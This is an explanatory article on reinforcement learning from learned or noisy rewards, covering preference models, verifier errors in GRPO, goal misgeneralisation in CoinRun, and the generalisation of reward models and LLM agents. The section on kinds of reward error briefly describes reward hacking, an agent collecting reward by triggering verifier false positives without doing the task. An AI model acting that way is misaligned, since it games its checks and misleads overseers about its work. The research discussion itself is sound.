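# Reinforcement learning with noisy rewards in unfamiliar states

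## How an agent learns from a learned reward

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called a reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to get higher rewards. In chess or an Atari game, the rules determine the reward. Most useful tasks have no built-in score, so researchers often train a second program, called a reward model, to score the agent's behaviour roughly as people would. Robots, game-playing agents and chatbots have all learned from reward models.

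A learned reward is usually wrong in some situations, because people misjudge what they see and the reward model must also score situations that nobody has judged. The agent also has to act in situations it did not encounter in training. The harm from a wrong score depends on how the agent turns scores into behaviour.

### The agent and its reward

Consider a robot that waters the plants in an office. *Introduction to Machine Learning for the Sciences* (2021) describes a simpler plant-care agent, whose state is just the water level and which can switch a growth lamp or send for someone to do the watering. The office robot's state includes its position, its camera image and the water left in its tank, and its actions include driving forward, pouring and waiting.

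The policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) defines it more precisely as a rule that assigns a probability to every action. In front of a dry fern, for example, the robot might pour with probability 0.7, wait with probability 0.2 and drive on with probability 0.1. A neural network usually computes these probabilities, and learning means changing the network's parameters.

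The agent's aim is a high return, which is the sum of the rewards from some moment onwards. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that lie further off:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Suppose the robot gets 0 for driving up to the fern, 0 for lining up its spout and 1 when water reaches the soil. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the return from the start is 0.81. With γ = 0.5 it is 0.25, and watering a fern at the far end of the corridor, many more steps away, would add very little to the return.

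A value function estimates the total future reward to expect from a state, or from an action in a state. Standing beside a dry fern with a full tank has a high value even though no reward has arrived yet, while standing there with an empty tank has a low value.

The true reward reflects what the designer wants, which in the office is healthy plants. The learned reward is the score the reward model gives. Researchers who build a test task usually know its true reward, but the agent may never receive it.

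### From reward to behaviour

A policy-gradient update changes the policy's parameters directly. The robot tries some actions, and for each one the algorithm computes which change in the parameters would make that action more likely. It then multiplies the change by a number that measures how well the attempt went, so the action becomes more likely if the number is positive and less likely if it is negative. That number could be the raw return, but returns vary a lot between attempts, so most algorithms subtract a baseline, such as the average return from that state, to get the advantage. If the robot's average return from a dry fern is 0.6 and this time it pours and gets 0.9, pouring has an advantage of +0.3 and becomes a little more likely. Had the reward model mistakenly scored the same pouring at 0.2, the advantage would have been −0.4 and the robot would have learned to pour less, because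 the update uses the score without checking whether it is right.

A value update changes the value estimates instead. After each step, the algorithm adds the reward to the discounted value of the next state, and moves the estimate for the state it just left part of the way towards that total. Suppose "beside a dry fern" has a value of 0.5, the step brings no reward, and the next state, "spout over the pot", has a value of 2.0. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the total is 1.8, which is 1.3 above the old estimate. A step size of 0.1 raises the estimate from 0.5 to 0.63. The first state gains value without any reward arriving in it because it leads to a state with a high value, and mistaken rewards spread to earlier states in the same way.

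Many algorithms combine the two. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), long a standard method for training game agents and chatbots, learns a value function and uses it as the baseline for its policy-gradient updates.

### Learning the reward from comparisons

Asking people for a numerical score at every step would be slow, and people's scales drift. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) uses comparisons instead, which are easier to give. A person watches two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one or calls them equal. If the person declines to compare them, the system drops the pair from the data. The agent acts and learns from the current learned reward while the system sends new pairs of clips to the person and refits the reward model to all the comparisons so far.

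The link between a choice and a reward is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning pairwise contests into scores. Let R(A) be the learned reward summed over the steps of clip A, and R(B) the same for clip B. The model gives the probability that a person prefers A as

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

In clip A the robot waters the fern, and in clip B it pours half the water on the carpet. If the reward model gives A a total of 2.0 and B a total of 0.5, the gap is 1.5 and the predicted probability that a person prefers A is about 0.82. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice, which is 0.20 if they chose A and 1.70 if they chose B. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the total penalty over all comparisons. Chess ratings work in much the same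 way, using the gap between two players' ratings to predict who wins. *PrefMoE* (2026) still uses this formula for robot-style tasks and treats a tie as half a vote for each clip. For chatbots, the two items are usually two answers to the same prompt, and the reward model gives each whole answer one score.

The formula depends only on the difference between the two clips' totals. Adding 10 to every clip's total would leave each prediction unchanged, so the comparisons cannot determine where zero lies, and Christiano and colleagues normalize the learned reward to an average of zero before the agent uses it. The formula also assumes that people almost never err when one clip is far better, but real annotators sometimes press the wrong key even on easy pairs. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which lowers the prediction above from 0.82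 to 0.79 and caps every prediction at 0.95.

### Replacing the reward model with a verifier

For some tasks, a program can check the answer. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for training that replaces the reward model with a verification function. A correct answer receives a fixed reward, and any other answer receives 0. For mathematics, the verifier typically extracts the final answer and compares it with a key; for code, it runs tests. When no simple rule can check the answer, a language model can act as the verifier, so "verifier" here means any program or model that marks an output right or wrong.

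Suppose the office gets its watering plans from a language model, and one training prompt is "The robot carries 1.5 litres and gives each pot 120 millilitres. How many pots can it fully water?" The answer key gives 12. In this setting, the prompt is the state and the model's whole answer is the action. The model receives one reward at the end, normally without discounting.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the DeepSeekMath paper introduced in 2024, is a common way to train on such rewards. It does without a value function. The model writes a group of G answers to the same prompt, the verifier gives each a reward r, and the advantage of answer i is the distance of its reward from the group's average, r̄, in units of the group's standard deviation, s:

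$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

For example, if four answers are 12, 12.5, 13 and 15, and only 12 is correct, their rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each, so the update makes 12 more likely and the others less likely.

If the verifier instead accepts anything within 5% of the key, the wrong answer 12.5 passes. The rewards become 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the advantages become +1, +1, −1 and −1. The wrong answer is now reinforced as strongly as the right one, which is reinforced less than before. A verifier can also reject a right answer. If the model had written "twelve" and the verifier recognised only digits, all four rewards would be 0. Implementations add a tiny number to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, but every advantage would still be 0, so the model would learn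 nothing from the prompt.

### Kinds of reward error

The lenient tolerance produced a false positive, a reward for behaviour that did not earn it. The rejected "twelve" was a false negative, a reward withheld from behaviour that earned it. Either kind of error can be random or systematic. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error random if its probability depends only on the correct verdict, and systematic if it also depends on the prompt or the answer.

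| | False positive | False negative |
|---|---|---|
| **Random** | A radio fault turns one "failed" score in fifty into "watered", whatever the robot did. | The same fault turns one "watered" score in fifty into "failed". |
| **Systematic** | The reward model gives a high score to any dark surface, including black bark over dry soil. | The verifier rejects "twelve" because its key holds "12". |

A random error occurs at the same rate however the agent behaves, so the agent can't learn to trigger or avoid it. The rate of a systematic error can change during training, because the agent may learn to produce the property that triggers a false positive or to avoid the one that triggers a false negative. Collecting reward through such errors without doing the task is a form of reward hacking. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) call a systematic false positive exploitable only when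 the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. Neither an average error rate nor Youden's J (the rate at which a verifier accepts correct outputs minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones) shows whether errors are random or systematic, or whether the agent can exploit them.

Human mistakes can be random or systematic. An annotator who misclicks adds something close to random error to the comparisons. But if the camera angle hides whether water reached the soil, every annotator will tend to make the same mistake, and a reward model that fits their choices well will reproduce it. Whether a reward is mistaken also depends on what the designer meant to reward. Gupta and Joshi point out that a correct answer reached through faulty reasoning is a false positive if the true reward was supposed to reflect sound reasoning, but is correctly rewarded if only the answer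 counted.

### Two generalisations

Training with a reward model separates learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*). The reward model learns the first and the agent learns the second, each from its own training data. A state is unfamiliar when it is unlike the states in that data, so it can be unfamiliar to the reward model, to the agent or to both.

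The reward model can fail even in states the robot has visited often. In this example, all the comparison clips come from an office where soil turns dark when wet, and the reward model fits them perfectly by giving dark surfaces a high score. The robot then trains for weeks in a second office, where black bark covers the pots. The robot becomes familiar with these pots, but nobody has compared clips of them. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) notes that the data barely constrain the learned reward where comparisons are missing. Every bark-covered pot scores as watered, so the robot learns to leave them alone and spend its time elsewhere. Its choices are excellent by the learned reward, but the plants die.

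The agent can also fail when the reward model is correct. Suppose the comparison clips now cover dozens of offices, so the reward model scores all of them correctly, but the robot practises in only one, where the dry pots always stand by the window. "Go to the window and pour" and "find the dry pots and pour" earn identical rewards there, so training doesn't favour the second. When the robot is moved to an office where the dry pots stand by the door, it drives to the window and floods the cactuses. The reward model is familiar with this state, though the agent is not, and would correctly give the flood a low score, but that wouldn't change the robot's behaviour unless training resumed. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists this problem separately from bad reward models because, even with correct rewards, a policy can competently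 pursue the wrong goal if that goal coincided with the right one during training.

Comparing the learned reward with the true reward helps to show whether the reward model or the agent is at fault. A high learned reward with a low true reward suggests a fault in the reward model. If both are low, the agent is at fault, but it may not have failed to generalise, since a robot that explored too little may never have learned the task. Leike and colleagues consider unfamiliar states a more serious problem for the reward model than for the policy, because further training can sometimes repair a policy if the reward model is sound. Further training against the bark-blind reward model would only make the robot more likely to leave those pots dry.

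## Why trained agents fail in states they have not met

The robot that flooded the cactuses had a correct reward and plenty of practice, but it had practiced in only one office. Researchers mostly study such failures in games and simulated tasks, where a program computes the true reward exactly, so a bad choice in an unfamiliar state cannot come from an error in the reward.

### States outside the agent's routine

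An agent that has played a game for millions of steps has seen only part of it, because its own choices determine which states come up. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sort a game's states by how an agent could reach them. On-policy states are those the trained agent enters when it follows its own policy from the usual start. Off-policy states can be reached through other sequences of actions, but the agent's policy doesn't lead to them. Unreachable states are valid under the game's rules, but no sequence of actions leads to them from the usual start. For the watering robot, the daily route to the ferns is on-policy and a storeroom it never enters is off-policy. An office with a new partition wall is unreachable, because the robot can't build a wall. An agent may have passed through off-policy states while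 exploring early in training, so only an unreachable state is certain to be new to it.

Witty and colleagues used Amidar, an Atari game like Pac-Man in which the player scores by crossing each line segment of a grid for the first time while avoiding five enemies. They rebuilt the game so they could alter it, and trained a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of each action from the screen image and picks the action with the highest estimate. They created off-policy states by letting the agent take over midway from a human player or a different trained agent, or by making it take 10 or 20 random actions before continuing. They created unreachable states by changing the board before play began: removing up to four enemies, moving one enemy along its path, adding a segment, filling in up to four segments, or starting the player somewhere else.

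The agent did badly when the board was changed. In one example, filling in a single segment cut the reward to about a tenth, even though it left the player with less to do. With filled segments or a new starting position, the agent mostly stood still, and many games ended before it had crossed anything. Agents trained on these boards from the beginning earned 77% (filled segments) and 90% (new starting positions) of the usual score, so the boards themselves were not too hard.

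The network's value estimates help explain the failure. On the ordinary board, its errors were small and split about evenly between overestimates and underestimates. In off-policy and unreachable states, it consistently overestimated future reward, and the overestimates were largest where the agent scored worst. Training corrects value estimates only with data from states the agent visits or states the network treats as similar. In other states, the estimates can be far off, but the agent still acts on them.

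Longer training raised the score on the ordinary Amidar board but slightly lowered it on the altered ones. Starting each training game with 50 random actions nearly doubled the reward in the human-start tests and on all the altered boards. Memorising a route works unusually well in Amidar because the game always begins in the same position and its enemies follow a fixed timetable. The drop in score in unfamiliar states may be smaller in games with more randomness.

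Agents sometimes do better in a noisy environment if they trained in one without the noise. *The Indoor-Training Effect* (Bono, Madan and colleagues, 2025) names this effect after tennis, where a player may learn the strokes better indoors, away from the wind. The researchers made 60 variants of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout, many of them by adding random noise to the transition probabilities, which are the chances that an action in one state leads to each possible next state. With noise, a ghost in Pac-Man can land on a square that no legal move would take it to. In several variants, agents trained in the clean game outscored agents trained in the noisy one when both were tested in the noisy game.

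The noise was in the transitions, not the reward. A food pellet earned 20 points and dying lost 200 in every version of Pac-Man, so the result is not evidence that an agent benefits from, or can tolerate, mistaken rewards. It also has little to do with unfamiliar states, because the main experiments used agents that store their values in a table with a separate entry for every state and action, so nothing learned in one state carries over to a similar one. The agent trained without noise tended to do better when both agents had tried much the same actions in the same states, and worse when each had explored parts of the game that the other had missed. That association was modest, with rank correlations of magnitude 0.43 in Pac-Man and 0.26 in Pong, but it fits the Amidar result, where an agent's later performance also depended on which states it had practised in.

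### Not knowing which environment this is

Training an agent on a wider range of states leaves fewer unfamiliar ones, but some remain in any rich environment. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that ordinary training optimizes the wrong objective for these states, even when the test environments come from the same distribution as the training environments.

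A simple example is a guessing game. The agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and names it. A correct guess earns 0 and ends the game, while a wrong guess earns −1 and the agent must guess again at the same picture. Each picture has one correct label, so the best policy is to give that label at once.

Suppose the agent has trained on a limited set of pictures and now meets a new one. Many labelling rules fit all the training pictures but disagree about this one. Say there are ten such rules, all equally plausible, and six of them label the picture a T-shirt, three a coat and one a dress. The agent's uncertainty is epistemic, which means that it comes from a lack of data and that more labelled pictures would reduce it. If the game stops after 100 guesses, the agent's choice of strategy has a large effect on the number of wrong guesses:

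| Strategy | If it is a T-shirt | If it is a coat | If it is a dress | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess T-shirt | 0 | 100 | 100 | 40 |
| Guess at random with chances 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 9 | 2.0 |
| Guess at random with chances 0.47, 0.33, 0.19 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 4.2 | 1.7 |
| Guess T-shirt, then coat, then dress | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

Always guessing T-shirt is right more often on the first attempt than either random strategy, but it has by far the worst average because the agent never recovers from a mistake. Eliminating labels one at a time works best, but the agent has to remember what it has already tried.

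The third row is the best an agent can do without memory. A label that the agent guesses with probability q takes 1/q guesses on average to come up. If p is the probability that a label is correct, the expected number of guesses is the sum of p/q over the labels, and the choice that minimises it is

$$q_y \propto \sqrt{p_y}$$

Taking square roots gives the unlikely labels a larger share than their probabilities would, since they cause the longest runs of wrong guesses.

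All ten rules agree on the training pictures, so the correct label is certain. Once adjusted to that certainty, every strategy in the table names the picture correctly on the first try and scores 0. The training reward therefore gives the agent no reason to learn elimination. Ghosh and colleagues trained a deep Q-network on this game with a standard set of clothing images. On test images, it either guessed correctly on the first try or repeated the same wrong label for the rest of the game. They compared it with two modified versions, one that guessed at random after a first mistake and one that worked by elimination. All three did equally well in training, but both modified versions did better than the original on new images.

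The general form of the argument uses a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which is a decision problem where the agent cannot see everything that determines the outcome. In the guessing game the whole picture is visible, but the agent can't see which of the ten labelling rules is the true one. Ghosh and colleagues therefore treat a test as if someone picked an environment M at random from those that fit the training data D, weighted by plausibility, and put the agent in it without telling it which one it was. They call this the epistemic POMDP. The expected test return of a policy π is its average return over those environments:

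$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid D)}\left[J_M(\pi)\right]$$

The equation assumes that the agent's prior beliefs about environments are well founded. Ordinary training instead maximises the return in the training environments, where the agent has had time to learn the right answers.

A policy that does well on average across unfamiliar environments can be suboptimal in every training environment. Ghosh and colleagues imagine a robot zookeeper that must find the otters in a new zoo. It can look through the enclosure windows, which works 95% of the time in every zoo, or read a hand-drawn map. In training, it learns to read every map perfectly, so it learns to rely on maps. If it then reads only 80% of new maps correctly, it would have done better to look through the windows, even though maps worked better in every training zoo.

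How randomly an agent should act depends on how uncertain it is in its current state. Standard methods for encouraging random actions don't take this into account, so making the agent act more randomly everywhere won't solve the problem in general. In a maze like those in training, the agent should go straight for the exit, but in an unfamiliar one it should be ready to try another way. *Why generalization in RL is difficult* (Ghosh, 2021), an article for a wider audience, describes the typical failure, in which the agent walks into a wall, remains in the same state, and so makes the same move again.

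Ghosh and colleagues also tested PPO on a maze game with only 50 training levels. Its return on new levels fell during training and ended below that of the random policy it had started from. Their method, LEEP, avoided this decline. It trains four policies on overlapping samples of the levels and penalises each for disagreeing with the combined policy. With 200 training levels, LEEP beat PPO on new levels in three of four games and matched it in the fourth. LEEP only roughly implements the full argument, however, and some of its gain probably comes from combining several policies, since an ensemble without the penalty also improved on PPO, though by less. Mathematical guarantees do not yet cover such cases. The bound proved in *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues, 2026) applies only to fresh episodes of the same environment.

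### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

The Amidar agent that stood still had lost its competence, whereas the watering robot still drove smoothly to the window and poured accurately. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) call the robot's kind of failure goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal. They consider it potentially more dangerous than incompetence, because a skilled agent with the wrong goal can reach bad states that a clumsy one never would.

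Their best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a platform game. The agent starts at the left of a level, must get past obstacles and enemies, and earns 10 points for touching a coin and nothing for anything else. Langosco and colleagues trained it with PPO on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps, always with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. Then they moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the right end, but it generally ignored the coin.

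A simple success rate hides this, because an agent running to the right bumps into many coins by accident. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a crude program that only ran and jumped to the right. The trained agent's small lead is plausibly due to its skill at staying alive. In one recorded level, it keeps jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

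"Run to the right" and "run to the wall" describe the agent's behavior in the training levels equally well. To tell them apart, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. In all 114 cases where it reached the wall, it kept going. Yet the value function that had guided its training gave the highest value to positions just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to its estimates. The policy and the value function had learned different substitutes for the coin. A correct value function would therefore not guarantee a policy with the right goal.

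The substitute need not match the reward exactly. In another game used by Langosco and colleagues, the agent earned points for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained where chests were twice as common as keys, so collecting every key was a good habit. When keys were twice as common as chests, the agent went out of its way, before opening the last chest, to collect keys it didn't need. They suggest that such habits are easy to learn partly because the agent encounters the substitute more often than the reward.

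Training on 100,000 levels made the agent skilful in new levels but didn't teach it to pursue the coin, because the coin was always at the right-hand end. When 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place, the agent went for the coin much more often in testing. Armstrong and colleagues tried to separate the two goals without any new rewards. They used a proprietary algorithm that compared the training levels with images from 50 new ones and proposed two possible reward functions, roughly "reach the coin" and "reach the right". After a person picked the correct one, an agent trained on it got the coin in 71.70% of levels. An agent trained on the average of the two, without human help, got it in 65.42%. The second agent hedges as Ghosh and colleagues recommend, but over possible rewards instead of possible labels.

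### Language-model agents in new environments

A language-model agent reads a text description of its situation, writes an action such as a search query or "open fridge", and reads the result. Two studies from 2026 trained such agents by reinforcement learning in one environment and tested them in others. The rewards were based on the environment's own measure of success.

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models of 3 and 7 billion parameters with GRPO. Their environments were an online shop (WebShop), question answering with a search engine (SearchQA), a crafting game (TextCraft), household tasks (ALFWorld) and a grid world (BabyAI). The models handled new tasks well in environments where they had trained. Training the larger model only on easy shopping tasks raised its score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5 out of 100. But the two models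 gained an average of only 3.3 and 3.4 points in environments where they had not trained.

In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, a study from Meta, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model in WebShop, ALFWorld, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and a simulated science laboratory (SciWorld). In a warm-up before the reinforcement learning, one version of the model learned to imitate expert solutions from SciWorld and unfiltered model-generated attempts, including failures, from WebShop and ALFWorld, but nothing from Sokoban. That version's scores then fell in all twelve pairings of a training environment with a different test environment. The table gives the changes in percentage points for this version and for the larger model of Xi and colleagues.

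| Trained in | Xi and colleagues: same environment | Xi and colleagues: average of the others | Liu and colleagues: same environment | Liu and colleagues: average of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +57.9 | +4.8 | +28.7 | −4.7 |
| ALFWorld | +65.4 | +3.1 | +60.6 | −6.7 |
| SearchQA | +14.9 | +5.9 | | |
| TextCraft | +47.3 | +6.7 | | |
| BabyAI | +21.8 | −3.2 | | |
| Sokoban | | | +35.7 | −3.7 |
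| SciWorld | | | +20.2 | −2.2 |

In both studies, the effect on other environments is small compared with the gain in the training environment, but its direction differs between them. Some of the losses look like forgetting. Liu and colleagues also tested a version trained with 20 steps of reinforcement learning in WebShop instead of the warm-up. Its success rate in WebShop fell from 34.4% to 15.2% after training in ALFWorld, which may have overwritten a recent skill. Such overwriting does not explain why the same version's success rate in ALFWorld fell from 25.8% to 10.8% after more training in WebShop. Xi and colleagues saw much less forgetting. Their larger model scored 86.5 in WebShop after training there and 86.3 after further training in TextCraft.

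Averages also hide large effects between particular pairs of tasks. Learning to search for answers in SearchQA raised the larger model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1, plausibly because both tasks reward well-chosen queries. Training in BabyAI lowered it from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues attribute the drop to the agent learning to depend on a list of available actions, which BabyAI provides at every step and WebShop does not. But the same training raised the smaller model's WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4, so dependence on the list cannot fully explain the effect of BabyAI training.

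These agents have the memory that the guessing game requires, because their earlier actions and the results stay in the prompt, but they do not always use it. Xi and colleagues describe an agent trained on household tasks that kept sending nearly identical queries to the search engine, got the same results each time and failed. An agent trained on SearchQA also went wrong at first, but it refined its queries until it recovered.

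Liu and colleagues looked for features of a training environment that protect performance elsewhere. Long state descriptions and tasks that need long plans seemed to help, though four environments are too few to establish that. Realism did not help, since training on the abstract puzzle Sokoban hurt performance elsewhere less than training on the household simulator ALFWorld. They then tested description length directly by adding irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to half the training episodes. For the version without the warm-up, this raised WebShop success after ALFWorld training from 15.2% to 23.8%, still well below the original 34.4%, while Sokoban success fell from 14.0% to 11.2%. All the models in both studies are far smaller than today's leading systems, so the size of these effects may not carry over to them.

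### When the reward is learned as well

In the experiments so far, the reward was correct, so any failure came from the agent. When the reward is learned, it can also be the source of failure. In *FM-IRL*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested several ways of learning from an expert's demonstrations on a simulated robot hand that turns a cube to a target orientation. One was GAIL (Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning), which trains a network to tell the expert's behaviour from the agent's and rewards the agent when the network classifies its behaviour as the expert's. When the starting and target positions varied only slightly more than in the demonstrations, GAIL's success rate fell from about 0.91 to nearly 0.5.

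Whether the policy or the reward was at fault depends on when the agents met the extra variation. If they met it only in testing, the reward no longer affected the policy, and the policy failed to generalise, although a poor reward during training could have left it fragile. If they also trained with it, the new positions were familiar to the agents but missing from the expert's demonstrations, so the reward is the more likely cause. Wan and colleagues plot a separate learning curve for each level of variation, which suggests that the agents trained with it, but they describe the experiment as a test of whether learned policies could adapt.

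Two other methods copy the expert's actions directly and so use no reward. Their success rates also started at about 0.91 but fell only to about 0.82. GAIL's larger drop therefore suggests that its reward is at fault, but GAIL also trains its policy differently. Wan and colleagues' own method, FM-IRL, stayed above 0.95 with up to one and a half times the original variation. It also learns its reward from the demonstrations, so a learned reward does not make failure inevitable. But FM-IRL also penalises the policy for straying from expert-like actions, and we cannot tell from the success rates how much of the benefit comes from this penalty rather than the better reward.

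A cleaner test would be to train the same policy network on the same varied positions, once with GAIL's reward and once with the true measure of success. If both agents dropped to about 0.5, the problem would be the policy or its training. If only the agent with GAIL's reward dropped, the problem would be the reward.

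## How a learned reward goes wrong outside its training data

A reward model scores any input, and the score doesn't show whether the model's training data contained anything similar. Researchers can study a reward model's failures separately from the agent's by keeping the model's training data constant and changing the inputs it scores.

### Many rewards fit the same data

The rule "reward dark surfaces" fitted the robot's comparison clips from the office with bare soil just as well as "reward wet soil" did, so more training on those clips would not favour the right rule. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) lists keywords, flattery and length among the features that language reward models learn to reward regardless of an answer's quality.

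The rule a network learns can depend on the random numbers used in training. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each of three language tasks, at each of three sizes. The models in each group of 25 had the same design and dataset but different combinations of random seeds, with five seeds for the initial training on general text and five for the later training on the task. They were almost equally accurate on new data of the same kind. The largest models for summarising Reddit posts agreed with the human choice 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different initial seeds each picked the best of 16 candidate summaries, they chose different ones more than half the time. Some of those choices may have been between equally good summaries, but models with different initial seeds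 also gave the winning summary a clearly lower score than the model that had picked it.

In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings. The models gave widely different scores to one correct answer about who created Superman. Part of this spread may be harmless because, as Eisenstein and colleagues note, the arbitrary zero point of the scores can differ for every prompt without affecting the fit.

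Errors that make a bad option look good are especially harmful, because the policy moves towards high scores. Banerjee and colleagues simulated a choice among three options in which the worst option also had the least certain estimate. A policy based on the estimates had a 39% chance of doing worse than one that chose at random.

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) describes three conditions that can make a reward model more likely to learn the wrong reward: irrelevant features, noise in people's stated preferences, and inputs that contain only part of the state. The paper also reports that a policy trained on a wrong reward tends to move into states outside the reward model's training data, where the learned reward is high and the true reward is low.

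### A wrong rule that still produced a good policy

*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) gave an early demonstration of this problem under unusually easy conditions. The reward model learned from an expert agent's moves, labelled with the exact true reward instead of human judgements. The environment was an 11 × 11 grid with one goal block, placed at random in the top left or bottom right corner. The agent earned 1 for covering the goal and 0 otherwise.

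In this environment, the learned reward closely matched the true one. Michaud and colleagues then measured how strongly each pixel affected the prediction, and found that almost all the influence came from the picture after the agent's move. The true rule also needs the picture before the move, which shows where the goal is. They guessed that the model had learned to output 0 if a goal was visible after the move and 1 if none was. The two rules agree in training, where the goal disappears from view only when the agent is standing on it. Hand-made pictures confirmed the guess:

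| Picture after the move | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| No goal anywhere | 0 | About 1 |
| Two goals, with the agent on one | 1 | About 0 |
| Many goals, with the agent on one | 1 | Negative |

Next, they trained an agent on this learned reward in a grid with goals in both corners. The reward now gave the wrong scores, about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly negative everywhere else. But the agent did almost as well as one trained on the true reward, because reaching a goal still scored higher than anything else it could do. A policy depends on how the rewards of its options compare, so multiplying every reward by ten would change no decisions. A tiny error can change the behaviour completely if it swaps the best and second-best states.

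The same rule could fail badly in another grid. Michaud and colleagues imagine an object that removes all the goals when the agent touches it. With no goal visible, the learned reward would be about 1, so the agent would head for this object and earn no true reward. They did not run this experiment, but the first row of the table shows the error that would cause the failure. The error does harm only if the agent can make the goals disappear in the new environment.

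Michaud and colleagues also trained reward models on two Atari games. In Seaquest, the model relied mainly on the score display, which changes at the moment the player earns a point. In Breakout, the display changes one step too late to be useful, and the model relied on the position of the ball. Removing the display left the Breakout predictions unchanged but made the Seaquest predictions much noisier.

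Without the display, the returns of agents trained on the learned reward fell by 24% in Seaquest, from 712 to 540, and by 37% in Breakout, from 141.9 to 90.1. The returns of agents trained on the true reward also fell, by 47% in Seaquest and 28% in Breakout, so removing the display may have made the games harder to learn, or the results may vary a lot between runs. Either way, the change in a reward model's predictions was a poor guide to the change in the agent's performance.

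### When the agent sees only some rewards

In some tasks, the agent can collect rewards everywhere but observe them only in certain places. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026) study this problem in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*. In a monitored Markov decision process, every action has a true reward that counts towards the agent's return, but a separate process, the monitor, determines whether the agent sees it.

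The test task also has a plant-watering robot, on a 10 × 10 grid with eight plants that start out dry. The robot earns +1 for watering a plant that is fully or partly dry, −1 for watering a wet one and −0.2 for spilling water on the floor. At each of the 100 steps in an episode, there is a 5% chance that one plant becomes drier. A neural network learns to predict rewards by training on the steps where the robot saw the real reward. A deep Q-network then learns action values from the predicted rewards, including those for steps where the real reward was hidden.

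In the first experiment, the robot could check its reward at any step for a penalty of 0.2. With the reward model, it learned to water plants well and soon stopped checking. Two simpler methods did worse. When the researchers replaced hidden rewards with 0, the robot kept checking at every step. When they discarded all steps with hidden rewards, it checked whenever it watered a plant.

In the second experiment, the robot saw rewards only in the left half of the room. Observation alone cannot determine the best policy here, because a room where watering the plants on the right is good looks exactly like one where it is bad. But the plants look the same on both sides, and the reward model carried over what it had learned. The robot watered plants properly in both halves and earned similar true rewards in each. (In both experiments, returns fell again when training continued for several million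 more steps. Mohammedalamen and Bowling suspect that the networks had become less able to adapt to new data.)

To measure how well the reward model carries over, they divide its average squared error where the reward is hidden by its average squared error where the reward is visible:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat{r} - r)^2 \mid \text{reward hidden}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat{r} - r)^2 \mid \text{reward visible}\right]}$$

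Here r is the true reward and r̂ is the predicted reward. A ratio near 1 means the model is about as accurate in both places, and a ratio far above 1 indicates what they call overgeneralisation. In the half-monitored room, the ratio was 1.004, with a margin of 0.013 over ten runs.

They then added four cacti to the unmonitored half. Watering a cactus costs 1 point, but the robot never saw this penalty, and it watered the cacti about as often as the plants. It could tell them apart, since the input codes a plant as (1, 1, 0), a cactus as (0, 1, 1) and the floor as (0, 0, 0). In the monitored half, though, the first two numbers were always equal and the third was always 0, so "water if the second number is 1" fitted the data as well as "water if the first number is 1". This may explain the robot's mistake, because the second number is also 1 for cacti.

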